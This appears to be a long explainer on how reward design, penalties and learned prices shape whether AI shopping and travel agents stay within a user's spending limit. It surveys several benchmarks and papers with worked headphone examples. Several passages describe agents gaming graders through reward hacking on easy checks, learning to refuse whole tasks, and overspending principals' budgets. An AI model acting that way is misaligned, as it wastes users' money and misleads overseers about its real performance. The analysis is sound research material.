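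But on the $500 card, $p$ is 1, so there is no refusal and no fee, and C wins by 0.2. The fee teaches the agent to avoid purchases the checkout would refuse, but the principal wanted it to avoid going over the stated limit. If the two always coincide in training, the reward can't distinguish them, and which one the agent learns depends on luck or on habits it already had.

Experiments in games suggest caution too. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained agents to play a version of Snake behind a shield, a program that blocks dangerous moves. The shielded agents did better during training, but with the shield off they did worse than an agent trained without one, even if they had lost 100 points for each blocked move. The paper suggests that the agents found it hard to connect the penalized moves with crashes that could come later. That explanation wouldn't apply to the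 headphones, because the purchase the checkout refuses is itself the overspending. I expect a fee would work better there, but nobody seems to have tested this with money.

A penalty can also be too large. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) compared removing invalid actions with penalizing them in a small strategy game. On the smallest map, agents scored 40.00 with invalid actions removed and 0.00 with a one-point penalty for each invalid action.

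*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler problem. Training that makes an agent less likely to take an invalid action in one situation also makes it less likely to take that action in situations it has not met yet, where the action may be valid, because the same internal numbers govern both. A purchasing agent that was often charged a fee for trying to buy $120 headphones with $100 might become less likely to buy them with $300. The paper's proof covers a simplified kind of policy, so how strongly this affects a large language model is an open question.

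### One policy for five search budgets

Two other fixes are to show the agent its balance and to vary the limit between episodes, so that it has to take the number into account. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) did both in *One Policy, Any Budget*, where they trained small language models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia with a budget of one to five searches. They note that a commercial search costs about half a cent.

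For the first 100 of 500 training steps, the model saw its remaining budget before every turn, while the budget fell from five searches to one. For the other 400 steps, it saw only the total budget, at the start of each episode. That total varied between episodes, and small budgets were the most common because the model did worst on them. Once the budget ran out, the model could no longer search and had to answer with the information it had. The reward was mainly for a correct answer, with a bonus for unused searches if the answer was correct.

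With a budget of five searches, the version built on Qwen2.5-7B answered an average of 43.1 percent of questions correctly across seven tests, against 40.3 percent for the best competing method. It also handled budgets of six to eight, which were not used in training. On one test, its accuracy rose from about 40 percent with five searches to about 42 percent with eight. That test has only 125 questions, so the rise amounts to two or three more correct answers.

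A model that saw its balance throughout training did noticeably worse when the display was removed, especially on small budgets. The model that had lost the display partway through training did better, and gained nothing from getting it back. An agent can come to depend on a displayed balance, much as the Snake agents depended on their shield. A purchasing agent may be able to keep its display, but it has to show the principal's limit. Showing the card's limit instead, such as $500, makes matters worse.

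The bonus for unused searches did more to reduce searching than the hard limit did. On one set of questions with a budget of five searches, the reported accuracy and number of correct answers per search imply that the model used about 1.1 searches per question with the bonus and 1.5 without it. Both figures are far below the limit, so the difference came from the bonus. The bonus rarely made the model give up too early. The model trained with it missed 77 questions that the version without it got right, and correctly answered 417 that the other version missed.

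The systems described so far put the limit in different places.

| System | What enforces the limit | What decides how to spend within it | Does the model get trained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated runs (Lamb and colleagues) | The environment ends the episode | The trained policy | Yes |
| INTENT | The planner blocks the call | The model, with the planner's forecast | No |
| Li, Deng and colleagues | The planner | The planner's choice among lines of research | No |
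| Sun and colleagues | The environment withdraws the search tool | The trained policy | Yes |

The trained policy doesn't enforce the limit in any of them. Sun and colleagues kept the cap on searches during evaluation, so their results don't show whether a model allowed three searches would stop at three if it could make a fourth.

### Taking the limit away

Evaluators can test whether an agent has learned to respect the limit by switching off enforcement and counting how often it stays within the limit anyway. Lamb and colleagues measured this rate, called natural compliance, for every reward they compared. The test is harmless with simulated money, since an agent that buys C on a $100 instruction has wasted nothing. In the strategy game, agents trained with invalid actions removed scored 40.00 on the smallest map, and 33.53 once those actions were available again. They kept most of their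 skill, but the score doesn't measure how well they avoided invalid actions. A purchasing agent could likewise keep finding good headphones while ignoring the price limit.

Training can also include switching the enforcement off. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) finds that an agent relies too heavily on its shield if the shield disappears suddenly, and proposes fading it out. The shield acts with a probability that falls over time, and when it doesn't act, a forbidden action goes through and earns a negative reward. In a shop, the checkout would refuse C nearly always at first, then less and less often, and the agent would lose points each time it bought C. Lamb and colleagues let some of their agents overspend from the start and gave any run that went over budget a score of zero. On the whole, these agents learned to succeed within budget more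 often than agents whose runs were cut off by the environment.

With either approach, the payment system must still refuse purchases over the limit when the money is real. No reward that Lamb and colleagues tried produced perfect natural compliance across all budgets and settings, and they conclude that a strict budget still requires a cutoff in deployment. That cutoff protects the principal's account, but it doesn't have to be present in training. To learn that a stated $100 limit applies even when the card allows $500, an agent needs a simulated card that sometimes lets a $120 purchase through and a grader that marks the purchase as wrong.

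## Limits checked in the grade

Under a graded limit, the checkout lets the agent buy the $120 headphones with a $100 budget, and the grader compares the price with the limit afterwards. The training record then includes the overspending and its score, so the policy can learn from it. How much the policy learns depends on how the grader combines the price check with everything else it scores.

### Price as one requirement among several

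Most shopping graders descend from the one that Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built for their simulated shop. Each request there describes a target product through its attributes, its options (such as colour or size) and a price limit, which is always higher than the target's price. When the agent buys something, its reward is

$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{m_{\text{att}} + m_{\text{opt}} + \mathbf{1}[p \le B]}{n_{\text{att}} + n_{\text{opt}} + 1}.$$

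Here $n_{\text{att}}$ and $n_{\text{opt}}$ are the numbers of attributes and options in the request, and $m_{\text{att}}$ and $m_{\text{opt}}$ are how many of each the product matches. The term $\mathbf{1}[p \le B]$ is 1 if the price $p$ is within the limit $B$ and 0 otherwise. The factor $r_{\text{type}}$ lowers the score for the wrong kind of product, because different kinds of product can share attributes. Butter and plant-based meat, for example, can both be "cruelty-free".

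One request in WebShop is for black-and-blue sneakers that have soft soles, suit rainy weather and cost less than $90. The two attributes, the color option and the price each count for a quarter of the score. A $900 pair that meets every other requirement scores 0.75, the same as an $80 pair that fails only the rain requirement. The price limit counts for less as the request gets longer, and with nine other requirements it is worth a tenth of the score.

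For the headphones, the price limit is graded as a sixth item alongside the user's five requirements. A scores 4/6, while B and C both score 5/6, because the extra requirement C meets exactly offsets its breaking the limit. In the earlier batch of three purchases of A, three of B and two of C, the average score is 0.771, so training makes B and C more likely by the same amount. C would still tie with B if it cost $1,200. If B were out of stock, C would score higher than A, and the grader would reward the agent for overspending.

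The formula generally gives high scores to purchases that almost meet the requirements. The best agent that Yao and colleagues trained averaged 62.4 points out of 100, but only 28.7 percent of its purchases met every requirement.

### Multiplying instead of averaging

ShopSimulator, the Alibaba environment, includes this additive reward and a stricter one that multiplies the parts:

$$R_{\text{strict}} = r_{\text{cat}} \cdot \frac{m_{\text{att}}}{n_{\text{att}}} \cdot \frac{m_{\text{opt}}}{n_{\text{opt}}} \cdot \mathbf{1}[p \le B].$$

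The factor $r_{\text{cat}}$ plays the same role as $r_{\text{type}}$. If the price check fails, the whole score is zero. With all five headphone requirements counted as attributes, A scores 0.6, B scores 0.8 and C scores 0. The same batch now averages 0.525, which puts B 0.275 above the average and C 0.525 below it, so training moves the policy strongly away from C.

A third option is to score a purchase 1 if it meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to learn in stages, because partial success scores 0. With a $100 limit, no headphones in the shop meet every requirement, so every attempt would score 0 and the policy would learn nothing.

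| Purchase with a $100 limit | Additive | Multiplicative | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, $60, 3 of 5 | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B, $95, 4 of 5 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 0 |
| C, $120, 5 of 5 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| C at $1,200 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is a problem when the limit is too low for any acceptable purchase. In the earlier example, the user had $40 and the only affordable pair cost $35 and met one requirement, so the right choice was to buy nothing. Under the additive reward, the $35 pair scores 0.33, A scores 0.5 and C scores 0.83, so the agent gets the highest reward for buying C, which costs $120, three times the limit. Under the multiplicative reward, the agent gets the highest reward for buying the useless $35 pair. Buying C and buying nothing both score zero, and a negative reward for overspending would break that tie.

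The ShopSimulator prompt also discourages the agent from declining to buy. It tells the agent not to buy if the shopper refuses, but to buy whatever it considers most suitable, without confirming, if the conversation ends without a satisfactory product. In an analysis of Claude 4 Sonnet's failed runs, nearly 80 percent of the errors at the moment of purchase involved buying without checking the details or after the shopper had said no. The prompt may have caused some of these errors.

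### One small model, two rewards

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with each reward in four settings. The model either received the whole request at once or had to draw it out in conversation, with or without a profile of the user. Each training run lasted 200 steps, with eight attempts at each of 32 tasks per step.

In the table below, the first number shows how often the agent bought something within the price limit, as a percentage of all tasks. The number in parentheses is the same figure as a percentage of only the tasks in which it bought something. It is calculated from the published scores, assuming that an episode without a purchase scores zero for price.

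| Setting | Untrained | Additive reward | Multiplicative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole request | 56.1 (92.5) | 82.8 (90.4) | 85.5 (90.9) |
| Whole request, user profile | 65.2 (92.3) | 88.3 (88.5) | 87.1 (89.5) |
| Conversation | 59.5 (86.6) | 80.6 (87.0) | 86.3 (88.5) |
| Conversation, user profile | 68.6 (84.6) | 82.7 (82.9) | 84.0 (84.2) |

The numbers in parentheses suggest that both rewards mostly taught the model to finish the task, although the first numbers make it look as though they taught it to respect prices. The untrained model already kept to the limit in 85 to 93 percent of its purchases, and after training the share was slightly lower in most cases. Some of that difference could come from the mix of tasks, if the untrained model tended to finish the easier ones. The multiplicative reward did better than the additive one in all four settings, but only by 0.5 to 1.5 points,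 and the results come without margins of error.

The strict reward helped more with the purchase as a whole. When the model had the whole request, the product met every requirement in 30.2 percent of tasks with the strict reward, against 28.1 percent without it. The figures were 38.4 against 33.0 when the model also had a profile, and 22.3 against 18.6 in conversation. Wang and colleagues report that the strict reward was better in all four settings, but in the fourth the figures are 28.3 against 28.4. They explain the advantage by saying that a product of several factors directs training to the weakest one, which in this environment was usually matching the options.

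Price was rarely the weak factor in the grade. When all eight attempts at a task stay within the limit, the check cannot distinguish between them, and that must have happened often with a model that already complied about nine times in ten. Even a heavy penalty for overspending teaches an agent little if it seldom overspends during training. Including tasks in which the best-looking product is over the limit, as C is, would fix this.

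ShopSimulator also can't teach an agent to save money. Human annotators checked that no similar product fully satisfied each request, so the agent never has to choose between two suitable products at different prices. In one example, the shopper has up to 550 yuan for badminton shoes, and the right pair costs 528. An agent trained on many such tasks might learn that the right product is usually priced just under the limit. That habit would help it in ShopSimulator but would make a real user who sets a generous limit overpay. These experiments don't test for the habit, though evaluators easily could by raising the limits and checking whether the agent buys more expensive products.

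### Baskets, coupons and budgets that change

Graders for a whole basket have to check the total. In ComboShoppingBench, JD.com's test with coupons, an exploration agent first finds a basket that can actually be bought. A program then works out the best legal combination of coupons for it, and the builders set the budget around the final payment, with some room to spare. The agent under test never sees that basket and can pass with a different one.

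This test counts a task as a success only if the basket suits the request, the response is clear, the sums it reports are correct, and the payment follows every budget and coupon rule. Unlike the two shopping rewards, it doesn't let a strong result on one point make up for a weak one on another. GPT-5.5 with extended thinking kept within budget in 86.3 percent of tasks and succeeded in 61.2 percent. Without extended thinking, it kept within budget in 61.9 percent and succeeded in 14.4 percent.

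The coupon rule is stricter than a spending limit, because an agent that misses the best discount fails even if the total is within budget. But Li and colleagues check whether the agent used the best coupons for the basket it chose. If the budget is a cap, an expensive basket within it passes with its best coupons, just as a cheaper one does.

RealWorldShop, from a team that includes JD.com researchers, again uses a training reward that adds up several terms. One term rewards meeting constraints, which can include compatibility and delivery as well as budget. An over-budget recommendation can therefore still score well, as with the WebShop reward.

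*RealWorldShop* makes the price check harder in another way, because its simulated users can change their minds. One user, furnishing a small kitchen, turns down an appliance that is too big and then revises the budget. The agent and the grader both have to use the latest budget. Training raised a Qwen3.5-27B model's score for keeping up with changed constraints from 0.57 to 0.93, on a scale from 0 to 2. Adding software that tracks the user's current requirements and blocks outdated recommendations raised it to 1.34. The score covers every kind of requirement, so it doesn't show how much of the gain involved money.

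### Pricing a whole trip

Travel planning puts more weight on the budget, because flights, rooms and meals all come out of it. TravelPlanner, the trip-planning test, checks both commonsense and hard constraints. Commonsense constraints are unstated, such as the rule that two journeys can't overlap. The traveller states the hard constraints, which include the budget. Under the official measure of success, a plan passes only if it satisfies every constraint of both kinds.

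Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Planner-R1*, compared that strict measure with more forgiving versions as a training reward. They added up five scores:

1. the share of commonsense constraints met;
2. the share of hard constraints met;
3. one point if the plan meets every commonsense constraint;
4. one point if it meets every hard constraint;
5. one point if it meets everything.

A plan in the wrong format gets zero. The dense reward uses all five scores, an intermediate version uses the last three, and the all-or-nothing reward uses only the fifth.

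If a request has five hard constraints and a plan is perfect except that it goes over budget, the dense reward is 1 + 0.8 + 1 = 2.8 points out of 5, the intermediate reward is 1 point out of 3, and the all-or-nothing reward is zero. Going over budget lowers each reward by the same amount as breaking any other hard constraint, such as the travel dates.

Zhu and colleagues argue that all three versions of the reward have the same best policy. That is right if the agent can find a perfect plan, since nothing else gets full marks, and they say that every TravelPlanner request has at least one. But the versions rank imperfect plans differently, which would matter if the traveller's budget were too small. The dense reward would then give 2.8 points to the over-budget plan and none to an agent that returned no plan and explained the problem. The all-or-nothing reward would score those two responses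 equally.

The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen3 model five times with each reward, using 180 requests. The table gives the average percentage of test plans that passed every check after 500 training steps.

| Reward | 8B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 39.9 | 42.3 |
| Intermediate | 13.3 | 44.1 |
| All-or-nothing | 0.0 | 44.3 |

All five runs of the smaller model failed under the all-or-nothing reward, and three of five failed under the intermediate one. Before training, this model had not produced a single valid plan on the test set, so its early attempts probably all scored zero and gave it nothing to learn from. The larger model could already produce a passing plan sometimes, and it did about equally well with any of the rewards. Partial credit may therefore be necessary for a weak agent to start learning, even though it also rewards plans the traveller can't afford.

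In longer runs, the best average pass rate reached 56.9 percent and most other kinds of error fell below 10 percent, but cost remained one of the main reasons for failure in both models. Only 21.2 percent of plans from GPT-5, which had no training on these tasks, passed overall, but 71.1 percent met all the hard constraints, a higher share than for any model in the 500-step comparison. The training gains therefore came largely from the commonsense checks.

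### Points for the easy checks

TravelPlanner's official code can also give partial scores, but Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) found in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* that these made a poor training reward. The code checks easy constraints before hard ones. Policies trained on the partial scores collapsed into undesired behaviour that amounts to reward hacking.

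The order of checks can cause this. Suppose a grader gives two points for naming a restaurant for every meal and a hotel for every night, and only then checks the budget and the traveller's diet. An agent can earn the two points with any list of real restaurants and hotels. If meeting the later constraints takes a long search that usually fails, the agent may stop trying to meet them and settle for the two points.

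Penaloza and colleagues changed the score so that the agent gets credit for an easy constraint only if it also meets the related hard one. For instance, the grader checks the dietary restrictions as soon as the agent books a restaurant. A grader could treat money the same way and give credit for a hotel only if the trip so far still fits the budget. On a $1,000 trip with $500 flights, a $600 room would earn nothing. This check still wouldn't catch an agent that spends so much on flights that it can't afford any room. To catch that, the grader would have to check whether the flights leave enough money for the rest of the trip.

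The dense reward in Planner-R1 also gave separate credit for easy and hard constraints, but none of its runs collapsed, so partial credit doesn't always lead to this failure. One difference is that this reward included large bonuses for meeting whole groups of constraints, which an agent could not earn by meeting only the easy ones.

### One dollar over, a thousand dollars over

All these graders check only whether the price is within the limit, except ComboShoppingBench, which also checks coupons and sometimes sets a minimum. A yes-or-no check leaves out two things a principal would care about.

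The grade does not depend on how far below the limit the agent's spending is. Pair A costs $35 less than pair B, but both are under $100 and pass the price check. Only B meets the fourth requirement, so B always scores higher, even if the user would barely notice that requirement and would much rather have the $35. With a limit of $300, pair D at $290 ties with pair C at $120, since both meet all five requirements. Making the price check stricter or giving it more weight would not change these results, because all of these purchases pass it.

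A pass/fail check on the spending limit also ignores how far the agent goes over. With a $100 limit, headphones at $101 and at $1,101 both fail and get the same score, though the buyer might accept the first and would return the second. An agent that used to overspend by $1,000 and now overspends by $10 gets no credit for the improvement. This matters most early in training, when an agent may overspend on nearly every attempt and nearly all its scores are the same.

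An all-or-nothing reward has a worse effect in tasks with several purchases. Suppose a trip is $1 over budget before the agent has booked dinner on the last night. The plan has already failed, so a $400 dinner earns the same reward as a $20 one. The agent could still cancel something to get back under the limit, and a good grader would encourage that. But if it can't cancel, or doesn't try, the reward gives it no reason to limit the overspending.

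A hard pass mark has one advantage near the limit. An agent that is unsure about a delivery fee has good reason to leave some room, since going $1 over reduces the multiplicative reward to 0. With B at $95 and an $8 fee, an agent that forgets the fee scores 0 instead of 0.8. The agent learns this only if the grader counts fees in the total, as ComboShoppingBench does by checking the final payment.

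### Tight, loose and impossible budgets

A pass mark can reward saving if the limit is close to the lowest possible cost. TREK, the trip-planning test, bases its limits on the cost of the cheapest valid plan. If that plan costs $1,000, a tight limit is between $1,020 and $1,100, a loose one is between $1,350 and $1,800, and an impossible one is below $1,000.

With a tight limit of $1,050, an agent that spends $60 more than it needs to on a flight fails. To pass, it has to compare prices and give up extras, so this reward could teach it to search for value. The reward could also teach it to always buy the cheapest option, because any upgrade that costs more than the margin makes it fail.

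With a loose limit of $1,800, the agent can pass with a plan that costs $800 more than necessary. It learns to stay under the limit and can stop searching at the first plan that does, much as the haggling models settled early when their budgets were generous. A grader could apply the tight margin whatever limit the traveller states, but then it would fail a $1,300 plan with a much better hotel, even when the hotel was worth the extra money.

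Of TREK's 800 tasks, 267 have no valid plan, because of the budget, the route or something that doesn't exist. These impossible tasks are the only ones here that reward stopping. To get credit, the agent has to refuse and name the right kind of cause; for example, it can't blame a missing flight when the problem is the budget. The shopping environments build each request from a product or basket that satisfies it, so an agent trained there never sees a case in which buying nothing is correct.

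In the *TREK* test, the strongest agent, GPT-5.6, produced a faultless plan for 46.2 percent of the 533 solvable trips. Most of its failures involved needs the traveller hadn't stated. It passed each of the other checks, including the budget, in at least 86.7 percent of cases.

Training on the same mixture would be risky for weaker models. The median agent solved 6.6 percent of the solvable trips, or about 35. If the three causes of impossibility are equally common, an agent that refuses every request and always blames the budget would be right 89 times. If correct plans and refusals earned equal credit, a weak model could score higher by refusing than by planning, and training would push it toward refusing.

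Something similar may have happened in another experiment by Penaloza and colleagues, which used τ-bench's simulated customer service. They removed the tool that hands a customer over to a human because it consistently led to reward hacking. That solved their problem, but a purchasing agent should hand over to a human when it can't complete a task within the limit. A developer who wants to keep that option could start with few impossible tasks and add more as the model gets better at the possible ones.

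## Penalties and learned prices on spending

A per-dollar penalty can distinguish between purchases that a pass/fail price check treats the same. The developer has to decide which dollars count toward the penalty, and can either fix the rate per dollar before training or let training adjust it.

### Charging for every dollar

The simplest penalty applies to all spending:

$$R = V - \lambda p.$$

As before, $V$ is the value of the purchase and $\lambda$ is the penalty rate, while $p$ is the money spent in the episode. At a rate of 0.005, spending $100 lowers the reward by half a point. The table gives the reward for each pair of headphones at three rates.

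| Purchase | Rate 0.005 | Rate 0.007 | Rate 0.012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, $60, value 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.18 | −0.12 |
| B, $95, value 0.8 | 0.325 | 0.135 | −0.34 |
| C, $120, value 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.16 | −0.44 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training moves the agent towards the option with the highest reward. When the penalty is below about 0.0067 per dollar, that option is C, which exceeds the user's $100 limit. Between 0.0067 and 0.01 it is A, and above 0.01 it is buying nothing. No penalty rate gives B the highest reward, although B meets more requirements than any other option within the limit.

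No penalty rate makes the agent choose B, because meeting one more requirement costs $35 when going from A to B but only $25 when going from B to C. Any rate that makes the fourth requirement worth $35 also makes the fifth worth $25, so an agent that would upgrade to B would always go on to C. On a graph of value against price, the straight line from A to C reaches 0.833 at B's price of $95, while B's value is only 0.8. If B's value were 0.85, the agent would choose it at rates between 0.006 and about 0.0071. A penalty on all spending can therefore exclude a good middle option at every possible rate.

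The penalty rate also doesn't depend on the user's limit. At 0.005 per dollar, the agent buys C whether the user allowed $40, $100 or $300. With a $300 limit, the penalty does prevent waste, which the limit alone can't do. Pair D costs $290 and meets the same five requirements as C, but it scores −0.45. But to set the rate, the developer has to know what a dollar is worth to the user, and a user who says "at most $100" hasn't given that information. For example, the switch from C to A at 0.0067 corresponds to valuing each requirement at $30.

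### Charging only above the limit

The second kind of fixed penalty leaves spending within the limit alone and charges for the excess:

$$R = V - \mu \max(0,\, p - B).$$

$B$ is the spending limit and $\mu$ is the penalty for each dollar above it. With a $100 limit, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.8 whatever the value of $\mu$. C scores $1.0 - 20\mu$, so the agent buys C if $\mu$ is below 0.01 and B if it is above 0.01. This penalty can lead the agent to choose the right pair, and it also rewards the agent for reducing a large overrun to a small one.

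But a rate that works for one product may fail for another. If the pair that meets all five requirements cost $101 instead of $120, it would beat B until the rate reached 0.2, twenty times as high. The less a tempting product exceeds the limit, the higher the rate has to be.

Very high rates also cause problems. Suppose the rate is 1 point per dollar, and eight attempts early in training include four purchases of A, three of B and one of a $1,200 pair with a value of 1.0. The expensive purchase scores −1,099 and lowers the average to about −137. Each purchase of A then scores 137.4 above the average and each purchase of B 137.6 above it, so the update hardly distinguishes between them, and the agent learns little from that batch except not to spend $1,200.

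Capping the penalty avoids this. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Agentic Routing via Boundary-Guided Training*, trained a small model to choose between an expensive language model and a cheap one at each step of a task. They measured each run's cost on a scale from 0, the cost of the cheaper of two reference runs, to 1, the cost of the more expensive one, and set any value outside that range to the nearer end. However much a run cost, its penalty could not exceed the full penalty rate.

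Another solution is to subtract a fixed penalty for any overspending, plus a small penalty for each dollar over the limit. With a fixed penalty of 0.3 and a rate of 0.005 per dollar, a $101 pair that meets five requirements scores 0.695, C scores 0.6 and a $1,200 pair scores −4.8. All three score below B, and larger overruns still score worse than small ones. Neither version gives the agent any reason to save money below the limit, so C and D tie again if the user allows $300.

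### Letting training set the rate

Instead of guessing a rate, the developer can state the limit and have training find the rate that meets it. The usual formal statement is

$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}[V] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[p] \le B,$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over episodes. This is an expected-cost constraint, which limits average spending but not spending in any one episode. Reinforcement-learning researchers call a problem of this type a constrained Markov decision process. Ma, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk*, credit the framework to Altman's work of 1999.

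The Lagrangian method combines the goal and the limit in one formula, using a multiplier $\lambda$ that can't be negative:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}[V] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[p] - B).$$

Training adjusts the policy to maximize $\mathcal{L}$ and $\lambda$ to minimize it. If the policy overspends on average, the bracket is positive, and raising $\lambda$ can lower $\mathcal{L}$ without bound. If the policy stays within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, and $\mathcal{L}$ is lowest when $\lambda$ is zero, which leaves only the value. So the policy with the highest $\mathcal{L}$ under the worst possible $\lambda$ is the one with the highest value among those that meet the limit.

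The term $\lambda B$ is the same whatever the agent buys, so it doesn't affect what the agent learns. The agent simply trains on $V - \lambda p$, the penalty on every dollar from before, with a rate that changes during training. This is why $\lambda$ is also called a learned price. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The agent attempts a batch of tasks.
2. The grader scores each attempt as $V - \lambda p$, and the update changes the policy.
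3. The training program computes the average spending $\bar{p}$ in the batch.
4. It changes the price to $\max(0,\ \lambda + \eta(\bar{p} - B))$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.

The price rises when a batch's average spending is above the limit and falls when it is below. Another well-known approach, *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam et al., 2017), keeps each policy update small and chooses it so that the estimated average cost stays within the limit.

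*When Should an Agent Refresh?* (Wang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) uses a learned price for a language-model agent's computing. A small controller decides how often the agent's model searches its whole context for relevant text and how often it reuses earlier results. The price changes more slowly than the controller's policy, which gives the policy time to respond. Each decision is penalized only for costs from that point on. For a travel agent, the choice of hotel wouldn't be penalized for the price of flights the agent can no longer change.

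### The headphones under a learned price

Suppose the limit is $100, the price starts at zero and the step size is 0.0001. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the agent switches completely to the best purchase before each price change.

| Round | Price per dollar | Agent buys | Average spending minus limit | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | C | +$20 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.002 | C | +$20 | 0.004 |
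| 3 | 0.004 | C | +$20 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.006 | C | +$20 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.008 | A | −$40 | 0.004 |
| 6 | 0.004 | C | +$20 | 0.006 |
| 7 | 0.006 | C | +$20 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 0.008 | A | −$40 | 0.004 |

From round 5 on, the price cycles, and the agent buys A once for every two times it buys C. Real policies change gradually, so in a real run the price might instead settle near 0.0067, where A and C score the same and the agent can buy a mixture. But B does not have the highest score at any price, so nothing in training pushes the agent to settle on it.

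The mixture is the best possible policy under the expected-cost constraint, even though it breaks the user's limit in 67 percent of episodes. An agent that buys C two times in three and A otherwise spends exactly $100 on average and gets an average value of 0.867, while one that buys B every time spends $95 and gets 0.8.

Whether this matters depends on whose money it is. If 900 shoppers each set a limit of $100, the constraint allows 600 of them to receive C for $120 and 300 to receive A for $60, because the average is $100. But the 600 who overspent don't receive the money the other 300 saved. If one company is buying all 900 pairs from a single account, it spends $90,000, the same as if each pair had cost $100, and may be happy with the result.

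Even the average may not match the budget exactly. Wang, Zhang and Liu note that their constraint holds only in expectation, so they tested saved versions of the controller on separate tasks before choosing one to deploy, with a fixed schedule as a fallback if none qualified. The chosen controller's average cost on the main benchmark was 0.524, which was over the budget of 0.50 but within the tolerance of 0.53. A shop's customers would probably accept a 5 percent overrun in an agent's average computing costs more readily than one on their own cards.

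### What happens when the limit is slack

If the user allows $300, no pair in the shop is over the limit. Suppose the learned price on spending is 0.005 when the limit changes. The agent buys C for $120, which is $180 under the limit, so the update would lower the learned price by 0.018. Since the learned price can't be negative, it stops at zero.

At a price of zero, the reward is the value alone, so C at $120 ties with D at $290. The agent may keep buying C because it learned to do so when the price was above zero, but the reward no longer favours C. At the best solution of a constrained problem like this one, either the price is zero or average spending equals the limit, a property called complementary slackness. In both cases, the method does not reward the agent for leaving money unspent overall.

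The learned price can also increase spending. When the agent in the table bought A for $60, the learned price fell, and the agent went back to C. This suits a principal who wants to use the whole budget. It is a strange behavior to train if the principal meant $100 as a maximum, because spending less in one month lowers the learned price on spending afterward.

Developers who also want the agent to save money could stop the price from falling below a small positive floor. With a floor of 0.001 per dollar, C would beat D by 0.17 even under a $300 limit. Developers would again have to choose a rate by hand, but a poor choice would do less harm because the learned price would still rise if the agent overspent.

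### Limiting how often the agent overspends

A chance constraint limits the share of episodes that go over budget:

$$\Pr(p > B) \le \delta.$$

If $\delta$ is 0.05, at most one episode in twenty may exceed the limit. Developers can train for this with the same method, because the share of episodes over the limit is the average of a number that is 1 when an episode exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. The reward becomes the value minus a learned penalty if the episode exceeds the limit. The penalty rises when more than 5 percent of the episodes in a batch exceed the limit and falls when fewer do.

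For the headphones, C scores 1.0 minus the fine and B scores 0.8, so the agent switches to B once the fine exceeds 0.2. The best policy under a 5 percent chance constraint buys B in 95 percent of episodes and C in the other 5 percent, for an average value of 0.81. This formulation selects B over A because it does not penalize the extra $35 that B costs.

A chance constraint limits how often an agent overspends, but not by how much. Suppose an agent makes 100 purchases with a $100 limit on each, 90 of them at $60 and ten at $460. The average is $100 and only 10 percent go over, so the agent would satisfy both an expected-cost constraint and a 10 percent chance constraint, even though ten people would each pay $360 more than their limit.

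Ma and colleagues handle rare, severe outcomes with conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in the worst few percent of episodes. In the example above, the worst tenth of purchases averages $460, so a limit on that average would catch the problem. They use the measure for an agent's failures on websites, such as forms that don't go through, but the same formula would work for money.

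Sometimes the agent doesn't know the full cost when it decides to buy, for example because of a delivery fee or an exchange rate. *Green SARC* (Besanson, 2026) describes software that applies a chance constraint to each step an AI agent takes. The software forecasts how many tokens the step will use, adds a safety margin, and allows the step only if the total fits within the remaining budget.

The margin has to be based on realistic data. On token counts from real ChatGPT conversations, a margin that assumed normally distributed errors covered only 92 percent of steps instead of the intended 95 percent. A margin taken directly from past forecast errors came within half a percentage point of its target. The risk also adds up over a task. If each of ten bookings on a trip had an independent 5 percent chance of going over, the chance of at least one overrun would be about 40 percent.

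### Separate prices for separate budgets

A business traveller may have $400 for a hotel and $150 for food, and her company may not let her move money between them. A single price on the combined $550 would miss some overspending. If an agent spends $450 on the hotel and $90 on food, the total is $540, so the price would fall even though the hotel is $50 over its limit.

Ma and colleagues give each budget its own multiplier:

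$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}[V] - \sum_i \lambda_i\,(\mathbb{E}[p_i] - b_i).$$

Each $p_i$ is the spending that counts towards budget $b_i$. In the travel example, the price of hotel spending would rise and the price of food spending would fall to zero. The paper's three budgets were 12 web requests, an average delay of 600 milliseconds and a failure cost of 3. The formula above is standard, but the paper's final training objective adds these terms instead of subtracting them, which would reward an agent for exceeding its budgets. That makes the reported improvements hard to interpret.

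The same problem arises when one agent serves people with different limits. Suppose half of the training requests allow $100, the other half allow $300, and the agent always buys C. Average spending is $120 and the average limit is $200, so a shared price falls to zero and the agent overspends on every $100 request. With a separate price for each limit, the price for $100 requests would keep rising until the agent changed its behaviour. Users can set any limit, so a developer would have to group the limits into ranges or train a small model to predict the price for each limit.

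Zhang and colleagues found a similar mismatch with fixed rates. After training their router with a penalty, they allowed it only 5, 10 or 15 calls to the expensive model per task. The router could see how many calls it had left, and software blocked calls beyond the limit. The table gives the average score on three tests of multi-step tasks for a router trained with a low penalty rate and one trained with a high rate.

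| Calls allowed | ALFWorld (household tasks) | SciWorld (science experiments) | AppWorld (using apps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48.0 / **54.2** | 45.5 / **50.4** | 59.0 / **64.2** |
| 10 | 54.5 / **56.6** | 51.0 / **55.1** | **65.0** / 64.8 |
| 15 | **60.0** / 55.5 | **59.5** / 54.5 | **66.5** / 65.0 |

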